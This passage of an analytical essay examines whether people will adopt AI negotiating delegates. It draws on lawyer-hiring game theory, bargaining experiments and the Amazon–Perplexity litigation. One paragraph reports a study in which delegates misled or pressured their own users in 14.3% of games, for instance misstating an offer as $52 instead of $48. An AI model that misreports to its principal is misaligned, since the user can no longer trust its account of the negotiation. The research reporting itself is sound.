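The study has an important weakness, because the parties chose whether to hire a lawyer. If lawyers turn down weak cases, their clients will win more often even if the lawyers add nothing. Ashenfelter and colleagues think this matters less in wage disputes, where a lawyer can strengthen a case by persuading the client to make a better offer. They also cite experiments that offered lawyers to randomly chosen people, such as tenants, and found that the lawyers helped. These experiments support the claim that a lawyer benefits the client, but they don't show that the lawyers' effects cancel each other out when both sides have one.

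Data from other settings show a similar pattern. In 755 disputes over dismissed workers, the union won 57% of the time when neither side had a lawyer and 65% when both did. It won 75% when only the union had one and 46% when only the employer did.

The same is true of civil claims that went to arbitration in Pittsburgh, but lawyers' fees make the game there less clear. Plaintiffs got 60% of their claim when neither side had a lawyer, 82% when only the plaintiff did, 24% when only the defendant did, and 65% when both did. If the plaintiff's lawyer takes a third, a plaintiff facing a defendant without a lawyer keeps about 55% of the claim with a lawyer and 60% without one. Against a defendant with a lawyer, hiring one raises the plaintiff's share from 24% to about 43%. So at that fee, plaintiffs had a strong reason to hire a lawyer if the defendant had one, but little reason otherwise.

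### Lawyers who make cooperation possible

In *Disputing Through Agents*, Gilson and Mnookin (1994) respond to an earlier version of the New Jersey study and challenge the view that hiring lawyers is a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that if each side can see whether the other has hired a lawyer and can quickly hire one in response, neither risks being exploited by coming without one. The 2013 version of the study argues that a lawyer hired early is worth more, because arbitration takes months and involves several hearings. But the study could not test this because its data did not show when each side hired its lawyer.

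The same question matters for AI delegates. If a person can start one as soon as the counterparty's delegate appears, being first gives little advantage. Each side might then begin without a delegate and bring one in only if the other does.

Gilson and Mnookin also argue that lawyers can help their clients cooperate. In their example, two people dispute $100. If both share their evidence, each gets $50. If both hide unfavourable evidence, each spends $15 forcing out some of what the other has hidden and ends up with $35. If only one hides evidence, that person gets $70 and the other $15. The clients can't escape this prisoner's dilemma by promising to be open, because a judge would find it hard to tell whether they had kept the promise.

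Now suppose some lawyers are known for cooperating. Each client names a lawyer before the case begins. A client who picks a cooperative lawyer and then learns that the other side has picked a combative one may switch at no cost. After that, nobody can change lawyers. This makes it safe to pick a cooperative lawyer first. If both clients pick one, each gets $50.

The lawyer's reputation makes this commitment believable. Clients pay more for a lawyer whom the other side trusts, and a lawyer who starts hiding evidence loses that extra income. The arrangement holds as long as this loss is larger than anything a client would pay the lawyer to cheat. The opposing lawyer only has to notice the cheating and tell colleagues, without needing proof that would satisfy a court.

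Gilson and Mnookin describe two ways this can break down. Both lawyers may prolong a dispute because they charge by the hour, or an important client may threaten to leave unless the lawyer fights. Large firms can better withstand losing one client, but a partner whose pay depends on that client may still give in. Reputations also weaken as the profession grows, because lawyers who rarely meet the same opponent twice have less chance to learn whom to trust. The number of American law firms with more than 50 lawyers rose from 38 in the late 1950s to 508 in 1985.

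Gilson and Mnookin's evidence comes mainly from family lawyers in California. Mnookin talked with 20 of them at a retreat, and longer interviews with five members of a specialist association followed. The members agreed on which lawyers cooperated and which fought. The cooperative lawyers exchanged documents informally with colleagues they trusted, and several turned away clients who wanted a fight. Gilson and Mnookin call this evidence only suggestive because the sample is small.

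Croson and Mnookin (1997), in *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, tested the idea with 86 Harvard law students, who played for money. Each student chose an agent to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. One agent always cooperated, another never did, and a third followed a mixture of moves that the student set in advance. Without a chance to switch agents, 17.5% of students chose the cooperative one, compared with 76.1% when they could replace it after seeing an uncooperative opponent.

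The second figure is based on first choices. Nine students with cooperative agents faced uncooperative agents, and all nine switched. Another 26 of the 46 students in that group had a cooperative agent on both sides, so a little over half ended up in full cooperation.

These "lawyers" were fixed rules, which makes them more like simple software delegates than like real lawyers. The students also knew exactly how each agent would behave, and they could switch agents freely beforehand but not afterwards. Real clients often lack these conditions. The experiment shows that many people will choose a cooperative agent under them, but not how often they hold.

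### Artificial agents and shared risks

In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues tested artificial agents in a related problem. Each member of a group received money and decided over several rounds how much to put into a common fund. If the fund fell short of its target, everyone was likely to lose what they had kept. Each person therefore wanted the group to succeed but preferred others to pay.

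In the experiments mentioned earlier, groups acting through agents reached the target more often. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that the agents worked as commitments. A person playing directly may stop contributing after seeing others contribute little, whereas an agent chosen beforehand continues with its plan. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents. Participants also wrongly expected artificial agents to contribute less than people.

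The result may not carry over to bargaining. Everyone in the group benefits if one member sticks to a generous plan, but a seller who sticks to a high price gains at the buyer's expense. Han and colleagues still list as an open question whether delegation makes people more or less cooperative.

### How AI delegates differ from lawyers

The most obvious difference between lawyers and AI delegates is price. A lawyer's fee may have kept some small unions in New Jersey from hiring one, while a cheap AI delegate could be worth using in almost any dispute. Where delegates mainly shift money from one side to the other, their use might spread further than it did among lawyers, though with less waste per dispute. But the cost may not stay low. Ashenfelter and colleagues point out that if spending more on an agent improves the result, each side will keep spending until another dollar gains it only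 a dollar. Principals could spend on computing power in the same way.

A developer can copy an AI delegate at almost no cost. The same model might act in millions of deals, so its reputation could form much faster than a lawyer's. A counterparty could rehearse against a copy, which might reveal a real price floor but also a weakness. However, copies of a model can have different instructions, so a buyer can know which model a seller uses without knowing whether the seller told it to lie. The developer can also change the model overnight. A provider that charges both sides for computing time would benefit from long negotiations, as lawyers who charge by the hour do.

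Lawyers need a licence, which takes years to earn, and they can lose it for serious misconduct. A small developer whose delegate gets caught lying may be able to relaunch it under another name. The developer then has less to lose by cheating than a lawyer does, so its reputation provides little security.

Lawyers have duties to people other than their clients. Professional rules in the United States generally forbid them to lie to the other side about important facts but allow some bluffing about price. A lawyer can refuse a client, as the family lawyers in California did. An AI delegate may also refuse to deceive, but only if its developer has trained it to refuse and its user cannot get around that training.

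## What AI delegates have won and lost in tested deals

In the two-choice model, whether delegates are worth their cost depends on three quantities: u, a user's gain against someone without a delegate; v, that other person's loss; and w, each side's gain when both have one. To measure all three, researchers would need to compare pairs of people, pairs of delegates, and people paired with delegates, all bargaining over the same thing. Most experiments leave out at least one of these pairings. Many also use simulated sales, in which nobody bears the consequences of a bad deal.

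### Delegates on both sides

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 of the company's employees let its AI model Claude trade their belongings for them in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each person then got a delegate that ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time, and had $100 to spend. The delegates posted listings and haggled in the office chat system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

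On average, participants rated the deals as about equally fair to both sides, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. This suggests that w was positive, because most of these things would probably not have been traded otherwise. But Anthropic had no comparison group that traded without delegates. The employees might have made just as many deals themselves if someone had set up a market and given each of them $100. They were also volunteers at a company that sells AI, and their delegates knew little about them. For example, one delegate bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

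*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people with AI agents. The 216 human participants traded coloured chips in groups of three for real money. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had private values between 10 cents and $1 for the other colours. If a player who values a blue chip at 20 cents trades it to one who values it at 90, they gain 70 cents between them. The researchers calculated the largest total gain possible in each game, then measured how much of it people and AI agents achieved from the same starting positions.

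In games with three colours, groups of people achieved 59% of the maximum, and groups of agents running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, achieved 62%. Agents running on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, also from 2024, achieved 42–45% across all versions of the game. The best results, 74–80%, came from a conventional program written for this game. It infers the other players' values from the offers they accept or refuse, then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

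Leaving aside the time saved, w was therefore about zero for GPT-4o, negative for Gemini and positive for the specialised program. The study can't measure u or v, because people played only against people and each kind of agent only against its own kind.

Delegates could also produce a joint gain by finding better matches. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which delegates for up to 100 customers dealt with delegates for 300 restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted certain items and features, such as empanadas and free parking, and the customer's delegate could ask businesses what they offered. Delegates using leading models of 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, served customers better than a rule that picked the cheapest business with the right items but ignored features. When the researchers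 gave each customer's delegate the three best matches, those using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

The delegates did worse when they had more options. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Delegates also tended to take the first offer that arrived, choosing it 60–100% of the time depending on the model, and almost never chose the third. If customers' delegates behave like this, a business gains more from answering quickly than from offering a good price.

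This study is only partly relevant to w because Bansal and colleagues counted customers' gains but not businesses' profits, and compared delegates with simple rules rather than with people.

The largest joint gains may come from deals that nobody would otherwise negotiate. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that firms can't afford to bargain with every supplier. Automation can extend bargaining to the suppliers they leave out, although any systematic error then affects many contracts. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* suggests that agents could negotiate discounts for consumers with internet providers or switch them to another phone company. The discount would only move money from the provider to the customer, but the switch might get the customer a more suitable plan.

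### A delegate against a person

The other two quantities, u and v, depend on deals between a delegate and a person, such as those Walmart's chatbot negotiated with human suppliers. If Pactum's claimed 3% saving is accurate, u was positive for Walmart, but v could be anything. The suppliers may simply have lost 3%, or they may have received something in return, such as a longer contract.

In 2025, Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its office, dealing with people for real money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money in the first phase. Employees gained at the shop's expense by talking Claude into selling them goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. However, some of them were deliberately testing how far they could push it, and models have improved since.

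Students in *PieArena* (2026) reached a deal with an AI agent in 92% of 89 in-class sessions and 93% of 55 final-assignment sessions. People are evidently willing to close deals with an AI, but deal rates don't measure which side got the better terms.

Whether v is positive or negative probably depends on how delegates bargain. In Qian and colleagues' games, the language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one. People gain from meeting such a delegate, so v is negative and nobody needs a delegate for protection. The specialised program asked for more than it gave, and other players often refused. Delegates like that would make v positive, as lawyers did in New Jersey, and would push people to bring their own. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment with advisors and delegates, non-users did slightly better than users, which fits the generous pattern.

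Qian and colleagues suspect that the models are generous partly because developers train them on cooperative conversations. If so, training a delegate specifically to bargain could turn v from negative to positive, even if the same people use delegates at first.

### Overspending and other failures

A delegate can also lose money through mistakes that a person would rarely make. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, studied such mistakes in simulated sales of cars, electronics and property. The main tests used 50 real products. Both delegates knew the retail price, but only the seller's delegate knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's delegate was not allowed to exceed its budget, which the researchers set at five levels, from 20% below wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. Each of nine models played both buyer and seller against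 every model, including itself, in negotiations of up to 30 rounds. The models ranged from the outdated GPT-3.5 to o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which were new in early 2025.

The smallest model in the main tests, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded the buyer's budget in about 12% of cases and sold below cost in about 8%. GPT-4.1 exceeded the budget in about 2% and sold below cost in about 1%. Stanford HAI describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone with a list price of about $1,000. The delegate negotiated a discount but still paid $900.

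Some delegates with large budgets revealed the budget when the seller asked, then accepted a price above the list price. Even when they didn't overpay, delegates with more to spend bargained less. The average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points across budgets. A user might therefore do better to give the delegate a limit below the true one. But weak delegates broke low limits more often than higher ones, or kept asking for reductions long after the seller had named its lowest price.

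These failures reduce both u and w. They also increase c, since a user who can't trust the delegate with a budget has to spend time checking it. The tested models are now old, and the newer ones among them generally kept to budgets better than GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B.

### When one delegate is better than the other

Zhu, Sun and colleagues also measured what happens when one side has a weaker delegate. They used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared prices in 39 negotiations that every pairing completed.

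| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Average price compared with two strong delegates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 14.1% lower |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 7.6% lower |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.9% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 2.1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1% higher |

The largest loss for sellers was a fall in price of up to 14%. Stanford HAI reports this as a loss of profit, and the paper also calls it a loss of earnings, but the fall in profit must be larger. If a dealer paid $8,000 for a car that would normally sell for $10,000, a 14% lower price would cut the profit from $2,000 to $600. The average price in these negotiations was about $1.4 million, so the percentages mostly reflect expensive property.

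Weak buyers probably lost less than weak sellers because they could not do much worse. Two strong delegates settled only about 6% below the retail price, so a buyer who paid full price would have lost roughly that much. A weak seller can lose much more, because the price can drop to the wholesale cost or even below it.

These tests measure how unequally two delegates split the available gains. They don't measure u, v or w, because both sides always had a delegate and no people played for comparison.

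Anthropic found a similar inequality with newer models. It ran four versions of its office market at once but carried out only the deals from the one in which every delegate used Opus 4.5. In two of the others, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The deals in those two versions still involved participants' real belongings and preferences.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are sizeable given the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. The estimated price differences could be somewhat too high, since Opus may have picked more favourable deals.

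The participants hardly noticed the difference between the models. After the experiment, they ranked their results from all four versions without knowing which model had represented them in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. They rated the fairness of individual deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale from 1 to 7.

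### The user's part in the result

A delegate's performance also depends on its instructions. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had participants write instructions for AI agents that negotiated the sale of a 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so they had $4,000 to share. Each participant wrote instructions for both roles and could test them as often as they liked. Participants received larger bonuses when their agents gained more from the simulated sale. Other participants negotiated the same sale themselves. Marginal Revolution's post *Agentic interactions* linked to the paper in December 2025, so the agents ran on models from that year or earlier.

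In *Agentic Interactions*, results varied at least as much between AI agents as between people, even though everyone had the same goal. The wording of the instructions explained about 63% of the variation. The participants' own characteristics explained about 17%, although the agents had no information about them. Better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency".

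The study compares pairs of people with pairs of delegates, the comparison needed for w, but its main findings are about how much results vary around the average. Delegates could leave the average gain unchanged and still move money from people who write poor instructions to people who write good ones.

In Project Deal, by contrast, some participants asked for a tough negotiator and others for a friendly one, but the tough delegates had no significant advantage. Tough sellers did get about $6 more per item, mostly because they had asked for higher prices to begin with. Anthropic acknowledges the conflict with Imas and colleagues. The results may differ because Anthropic only compared aggressive instructions with all others, after a short interview, whereas Imas and colleagues' participants wrote and tested a full strategy. Telling a delegate what to offer first and when to walk away may help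 much more than telling it to be aggressive. Principles of human negotiation also mattered in a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, which Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran for *Advancing AI Negotiations*.

With newer models, keeping the user involved also helps. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The delegates on both sides used the same model. In some runs, one side's delegate could consult its user, played by another AI model, and that side gained 13.7% more on average. The increase ranged from 2% with Claude Sonnet 5 (not statistically significant) to 19% with Claude Haiku 4.5. A user who only sent replies such as "I'll leave it to you" made no difference, while a proper conversation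 before the negotiation gave about half the benefit.

The benefit was largest in games where the two sides only settled a price or split a sum of money. It was close to zero in two games with several kinds of goods, where both sides can gain by trading what they value less. The user's advice therefore seems mostly to win a larger share of the gain, which is little evidence about w. A real person might also give worse advice than a capable AI model.

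Consulting the user also had a drawback. Pan and colleagues found that delegates misled or pressured their own user in 14.3% of these games. One delegate told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the real offer was $48. This behaviour was not associated with better results.

### Whether unequal quality spreads delegates

Someone whose delegate is weaker than the other side's can keep it, pay for a better one or come alone. Coming alone makes sense only if the weak delegate would lose more than the person would. In the earlier example with w = 3, v = 1 and c = 2, each side gets 1 if both bring equal delegates, and a side that comes alone against a delegate gets −1. If the other side's better delegate takes an extra 1, the weaker side gets 0 and is better off keeping its delegate. If it takes an extra 3, the weaker side gets −2 and is better off coming alone, as long as the better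 delegate wouldn't also take more from a person.

To find out which case applies, researchers would have to let the same strong delegate bargain against both weak delegates and people. Neither Anthropic nor Zhu, Sun and colleagues did this. With the weakest models of early 2025, negotiating without a delegate may well have been better, because few people would accidentally spend $900 when they had meant to spend $500. Jiaxin Pei, who worked on *The Automated but Risky Game*, told Stanford HAI that he wouldn't let an AI negotiate his next car purchase, and advised consumers to use agents to search for information instead. As cheap models make fewer such mistakes, fewer people should avoid delegates because of poor quality.

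The evidence for a race is somewhat stronger. If Opus had cost $1 more per deal than Haiku in Anthropic's market, a buyer or seller who upgraded alone would have gained about $1.50 after paying the extra $1. If both had upgraded, the effects on the price would nearly have cancelled out, leaving each about $1 worse off. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the New Jersey arbitration cases, except that the parties are choosing between a cheap and an expensive delegate rather than deciding whether to have one.

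Upgrading would be less wasteful if better delegates found deals that weaker ones missed. Opus users made two more deals each on average, but they may have taken those deals from Haiku users. Of the 782 deals in the four markets, 186 came from the one that Anthropic carried out, which used Opus on every side. The other three averaged 199. The comparison is rough because one of those three also used only Opus, but it gives no sign that better models increased the total.

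People also have to notice that they are losing before they will race for the best model. Anthropic's participants didn't notice, even when they could see the results of all four markets. Someone who sells one used car will never learn what a better delegate would have got, but a firm with thousands of similar contracts can try two models on different suppliers and compare the prices. Firms are therefore more likely to join the race, while consumers may keep a weaker delegate and lose a little in each deal. Use of delegates would then still be universal, but less fair.

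How long a race lasts depends on what makes a delegate good. If it is the size of the model, whoever can pay for more computing power regains the advantage with each new generation of models. But in Qian and colleagues' games, a simple specialised program beat both language models, and in Imas and colleagues' car sale, the instructions mattered far more than the model. Developers could build a good strategy into every delegate, including the free ones, at almost no extra cost, and this would close much of the gap between users.

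## Why people and platforms may refuse delegates

A delegate can bargain well and still go unused. Its principal may not want to give up the decision, the people it bargains with may treat it worse than they would treat a person, and a marketplace can block it.

### People prefer an advisor

In the chip-trading experiment by Zhu and colleagues, more than twice as many people wanted an advisor as wanted a delegate. The 243 participants played in groups of three and earned a bonus that depended on their gains. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two accepted or declined.

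Each group played one game with the Advisor available, one with the Delegate, and one with a Coach, which commented on a move the player had drafted. Players could change or ignore the Advisor's suggestions but couldn't veto the Delegate's moves. All three kinds of help were optional and used the same agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In simulated games where the agent played every seat, it achieved 59.5% of the largest possible gain, compared with 53.7% for groups of people without AI.

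| Help available | Players who would choose it again | Change in the group's gain | p-value before correction | p-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | +0.006 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Coach | 15% | +0.026 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Delegate | 19% | +0.084 | 0.033 | 0.10 |

The changes are shares of the largest possible gain, so groups with the Delegate came about eight percentage points closer to it than groups without AI. The paper's abstract describes this increase as significant, but it is significant only before correcting for testing three kinds of help at once. The groups without AI also came from an earlier study, so their participants may have differed from the others, even though the researchers recruited and paid both sets in the same way.

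Zhu and colleagues attribute the Delegate's advantage to a "human filter" on the other two tools, since players could change or ignore their suggestions but could not change the Delegate's offers. Players who asked the Advisor for an offer sent it unchanged 71% of the time, but when they changed it, they more often made the trade smaller than larger. Fewer than a third of players with the Coach changed an offer after its feedback.

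The filter can't be the whole explanation, because the Advisor's accepted trades were nearly as valuable as the Delegate's and just as common. The games differed mainly in the trades that people proposed by hand, which created 16% more joint gain when the Delegate was available than when the Advisor was. Players may have copied the Delegate's bolder offers, or better bargainers may have chosen to play by hand in those games. The Advisor was also less practical to use, because the AI took more than ten seconds to answer and players had only 60 seconds per turn to read its suggestion and decide.

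Players who preferred the Advisor often mentioned keeping control. The 21% who wanted no AI at all were slightly less confident in their own play than the other players, so they probably refused it out of distrust rather than overconfidence. Zhu and colleagues cite Dietvorst and colleagues (2018), who found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly.

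Players gave these preferences after trying all three kinds of help, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain them. But the instructions did not mention how well the agent played, and players couldn't see how a game would have gone with the Delegate. Someone who had watched a delegate save them money for a year might choose differently.

### Leaving delegation to others

In games with the Delegate, non-users did slightly better than users (0.218 against 0.201), and both did better than people without AI (0.179). If the non-users' gain came from other players' delegates, each player has a reason to free-ride by letting the others delegate. A non-user would then get better offers and gain slightly more than a user, without giving up control. If all three players wait for the others to delegate, nobody does, and everyone is back at about 0.179.

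Free-riding alone shouldn't reduce use to zero, as long as the first person to use a delegate is better off overall. As use falls, free-riders have fewer delegates to benefit from, so use would more likely settle at a partial level, as in the earlier model.

Zhu and colleagues think the main obstacle is psychological. They estimate that delegating raised a player's gain by 0.043, which isn't statistically significant, and conclude that delegating helps players but people dislike giving up control. However, they calculated this figure by dividing the average gain from having the Delegate available by the share of players who used it, which assumes that the other players gained nothing. Non-users account for about half of that average gain, and users did only 0.022 better than people without AI.

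Players chose for themselves whether to delegate, so the experiment does not show whether a player who switched to the Delegate would have gained even that much. Researchers would have to make randomly chosen players delegate to find out, as Zhu and colleagues suggest.

### When people know they face an AI

The experiment also can't show whether people avoid or punish those who use a delegate, because players couldn't tell who was using one. They appeared under names such as Bear and Bird, and saw only each other's offers and the reasons for them. Zhu and colleagues warn that the benefits to other players might disappear if everyone knew about the AI and became more suspicious.

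In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people bargain over how to divide 100 points with either another person or an AI agent based on GPT. The first player made an offer, the second could reject it and make a counteroffer, and the first could reject that and make a final offer. If the second player rejected the final offer, both got nothing. Participants played ten rounds, and one randomly chosen round determined their bonus.

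Each delay to a new stage cut the first player's points to 60% of their previous value and the second player's to 40%. An even split was worth 50 points to each player at the first stage. At the next stage, it was worth 30 to the first player and 20 to the second.

This gives the first player a strong position. If both players cared only about money, the first could claim all 100 points at the final stage, when they would be worth 36. To prevent that, the second player would have to offer 60 points at the second stage, which would also be worth 36. The second player would keep 40 points, worth 16, so the first player would only need to offer 16 points at the start.

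People in such experiments usually care about fairness too. Fu and colleagues found that participants offered more to other people than to the AI but were about equally willing to accept an unfair offer from either.

In a third version of the experiment, the AI's earnings could affect another participant's payment. People then accepted unfair offers from the AI more readily and reached agreements sooner, but they did not offer it significantly more. Fu and colleagues suggest that the first player's strong position may have left little room for generosity.

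The third version is the closest to dealing with a delegate, since a delegate always acts for someone. People who know this may be fairly willing to accept a delegate's offers but still make it stingy ones. The principal in this experiment was another participant, though, and people may care less about a large company.

Fu and colleagues review other experiments with mixed results on how much people mind bargaining with AI. Erlei and colleagues (2022) found that many people preferred a human opponent even when they had to pay for one. Ozkes and colleagues (2024) found little difference overall in how people treated human and algorithmic opponents. In a repeated game, Borthakur and colleagues (2025) found that people rejected unfavourable offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person, but rejected favourable ones less often.

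Two studies used tasks closer to ordinary negotiations. Sondern and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine negotiating a job offer. Participants expected less trust when the other side was an AI, and giving the AI an avatar did not raise it. Chen and Huang (2026) had people act as retailers and bargain with an AI supplier over price and quantity. Most results resembled those of bargaining between people, but the AI supplier got higher prices when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could only exchange structured offers.

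Distrust therefore seems more likely to worsen a delegate's terms than to stop people from dealing with it. In the two-choice model, lower offers to a delegate reduce u, the user's gain when the other side has no delegate, but not w, the gain when both sides have one. Most of Walmart's suppliers reportedly preferred its chatbot to a human negotiator, so the dislike found in laboratories may also matter less when an AI saves the other side time.

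Some of this distrust will probably fade as AI negotiators become common, but people could also learn to distrust them after bad experiences. A principal whose delegate gets worse offers has a reason to hide the delegate, unless a law requires disclosure. People who know that others hide their delegates may suspect everyone who negotiates by text of using one, including those who write their own messages.

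### Errors, control and blame

Users may also refuse delegates because they fear mistakes. Stronger models exceeded their budgets far less often than weaker ones in the simulated sales described earlier, so this fear should fade for small purchases as models improve. But for a house or a large supply contract, even a 1% chance of a serious mistake could be too high.

Even if AI delegates make fewer mistakes, someone still has to pay for the ones they make. Zhu and colleagues describe an "accountability vacuum", in which it is unclear whether to blame the principal, the AI or its developers for a loss. Clear rules may also discourage people from using delegates. Target's terms, for example, make shoppers responsible for their agents' mistakes.

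Blame matters especially inside firms. Suppose a purchasing manager could let a delegate negotiate a contract. If the delegate gets a good price, the firm keeps the savings and the manager's skill is less visible, but if it gets a bad one, the manager may have to explain why nobody checked the contract. So the manager can have good reason to refuse a delegate that would benefit the firm. Experience with delegates won't remove this obstacle unless firms change whom they reward and blame.

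Users could have more control through what Zhu and colleagues call a "veto window", in which the delegate shows the user a deal and goes ahead unless the user objects within a set time. This might satisfy people who want an advisor while keeping most of the delegate's advantage. But a user who feels obliged to check every deal saves little time, and one who changes many of them is again filtering the delegate's decisions.

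Users also have to trust the provider with their private information. In November 2026, two users of Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant, sued its maker, Perplexity. They claim that it kept recording the websites they visited after they turned off a setting that allowed this, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*. One said he used Comet for online banking and medical research. No court has ruled on the claim. Such fears matter more for a delegate, which may also know the most its principal would pay.

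### Platforms that block agents

A marketplace can refuse agents even when its customers want to use them. Perplexity's assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon asked Perplexity to stop, then sued in November 2025. In March 2026, a federal judge ordered Perplexity to stay off the site, but an appeals court suspended the order the same month (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned the order banning Perplexity's AI shopping tools. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes this as the first ruling by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

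The case depended on whether Amazon could show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without permission, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains the court's reasoning. Comet runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's pages there. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions such as what to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court therefore held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers with the assistant's help.

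The judges also worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. They wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking law and a similar California law. Wilson Sonsini notes that agents' developers could still be liable on other grounds, such as breach of contract. A newsletter from the legal-services company HaystackID says a footnote in the ruling preserved Amazon's ability to police automated shopping through its terms of service.

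Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended lawsuit accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court about what its servers do. On 1 December, a federal judge dismissed parts of this lawsuit but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). The August ruling depended on how Comet reaches Amazon, so an assistant that works differently on a phone might not get the same protection.

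A win in court doesn't oblige Amazon to let an agent in. In September, Amazon blocked Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that users who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" violated Amazon's Conditions of Use.

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also complains that Meta's assistant, Muse, does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the assistant can't see passwords or payment methods.

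Better security and a label that identifies the agent could answer some of these complaints, but they wouldn't remove Amazon's commercial reasons for blocking agents. Amazon told reporters that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Perplexity argues that Amazon objects because agents don't look at ads. Amazon also has its own assistant, Rufus. An outside agent that compares shops could send customers elsewhere.

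These motives won't fade with experience, but blocking agents may come to lose shops more sales. Agents still make few purchases, so Amazon probably loses little by turning them away. If many shoppers came to rely on agents, a shop that refused them would lose customers to shops that accepted them. But when the largest shops block agents, they can also make agents less useful, so fewer shoppers rely on them and the shops keep losing little.

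Unlike Amazon, Walmart and Target allow agents, so a person might use an agent at those stores and still shop on Amazon themselves.

The dispute so far is about agents that pay listed prices. Where people haggle, some sellers and marketplaces already have their own AI negotiators. Fu and colleagues mention Nibble, which haggles with customers of the clothing retailer ASOS, and a bargaining agent on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. A marketplace that provides its own negotiator has another reason to exclude outside ones. People might then use delegates everywhere, but only ones the marketplace controls.

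### Separate markets or no use

When some people or platforms refuse delegates, users can still deal with each other, and in the two-choice model this can keep delegates in use. With c = 2, u = 1, v = 1 and w = 3, a 20% share of users was too small for delegate use to survive when everyone met at random.

Now suppose that people without delegates refuse to deal with delegates, and both groups are large enough for everyone to find a partner. Users meet only each other and gain 3 − 2 = 1 each, while non-users get 0. Use therefore survives at 20%, and grows if others will join. Refusal can help delegates that are useful mainly with other delegates, because users no longer waste them on people without them.

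The opposite happens when delegates only move money from one side to the other, as with c = 1, u = 3, v = 3 and w = 0. If refusal leaves users able to deal only with each other, they get −1, so they would do better to give up their delegates and get 0, as non-users do. Refusal then ends the wasteful competition and leads to no use.

But refusing delegates works only if people can recognise them. With the same numbers, a person who secretly uses a delegate against someone without one gains 2, so hidden delegates would soon spread through a market meant to exclude them. Refusal is therefore likely to lead to no use only where delegates add little to a deal and are hard to hide. They are easier to exclude from an in-person meeting than from an email negotiation.

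## Whether honest delegates can survive competition from deceptive ones

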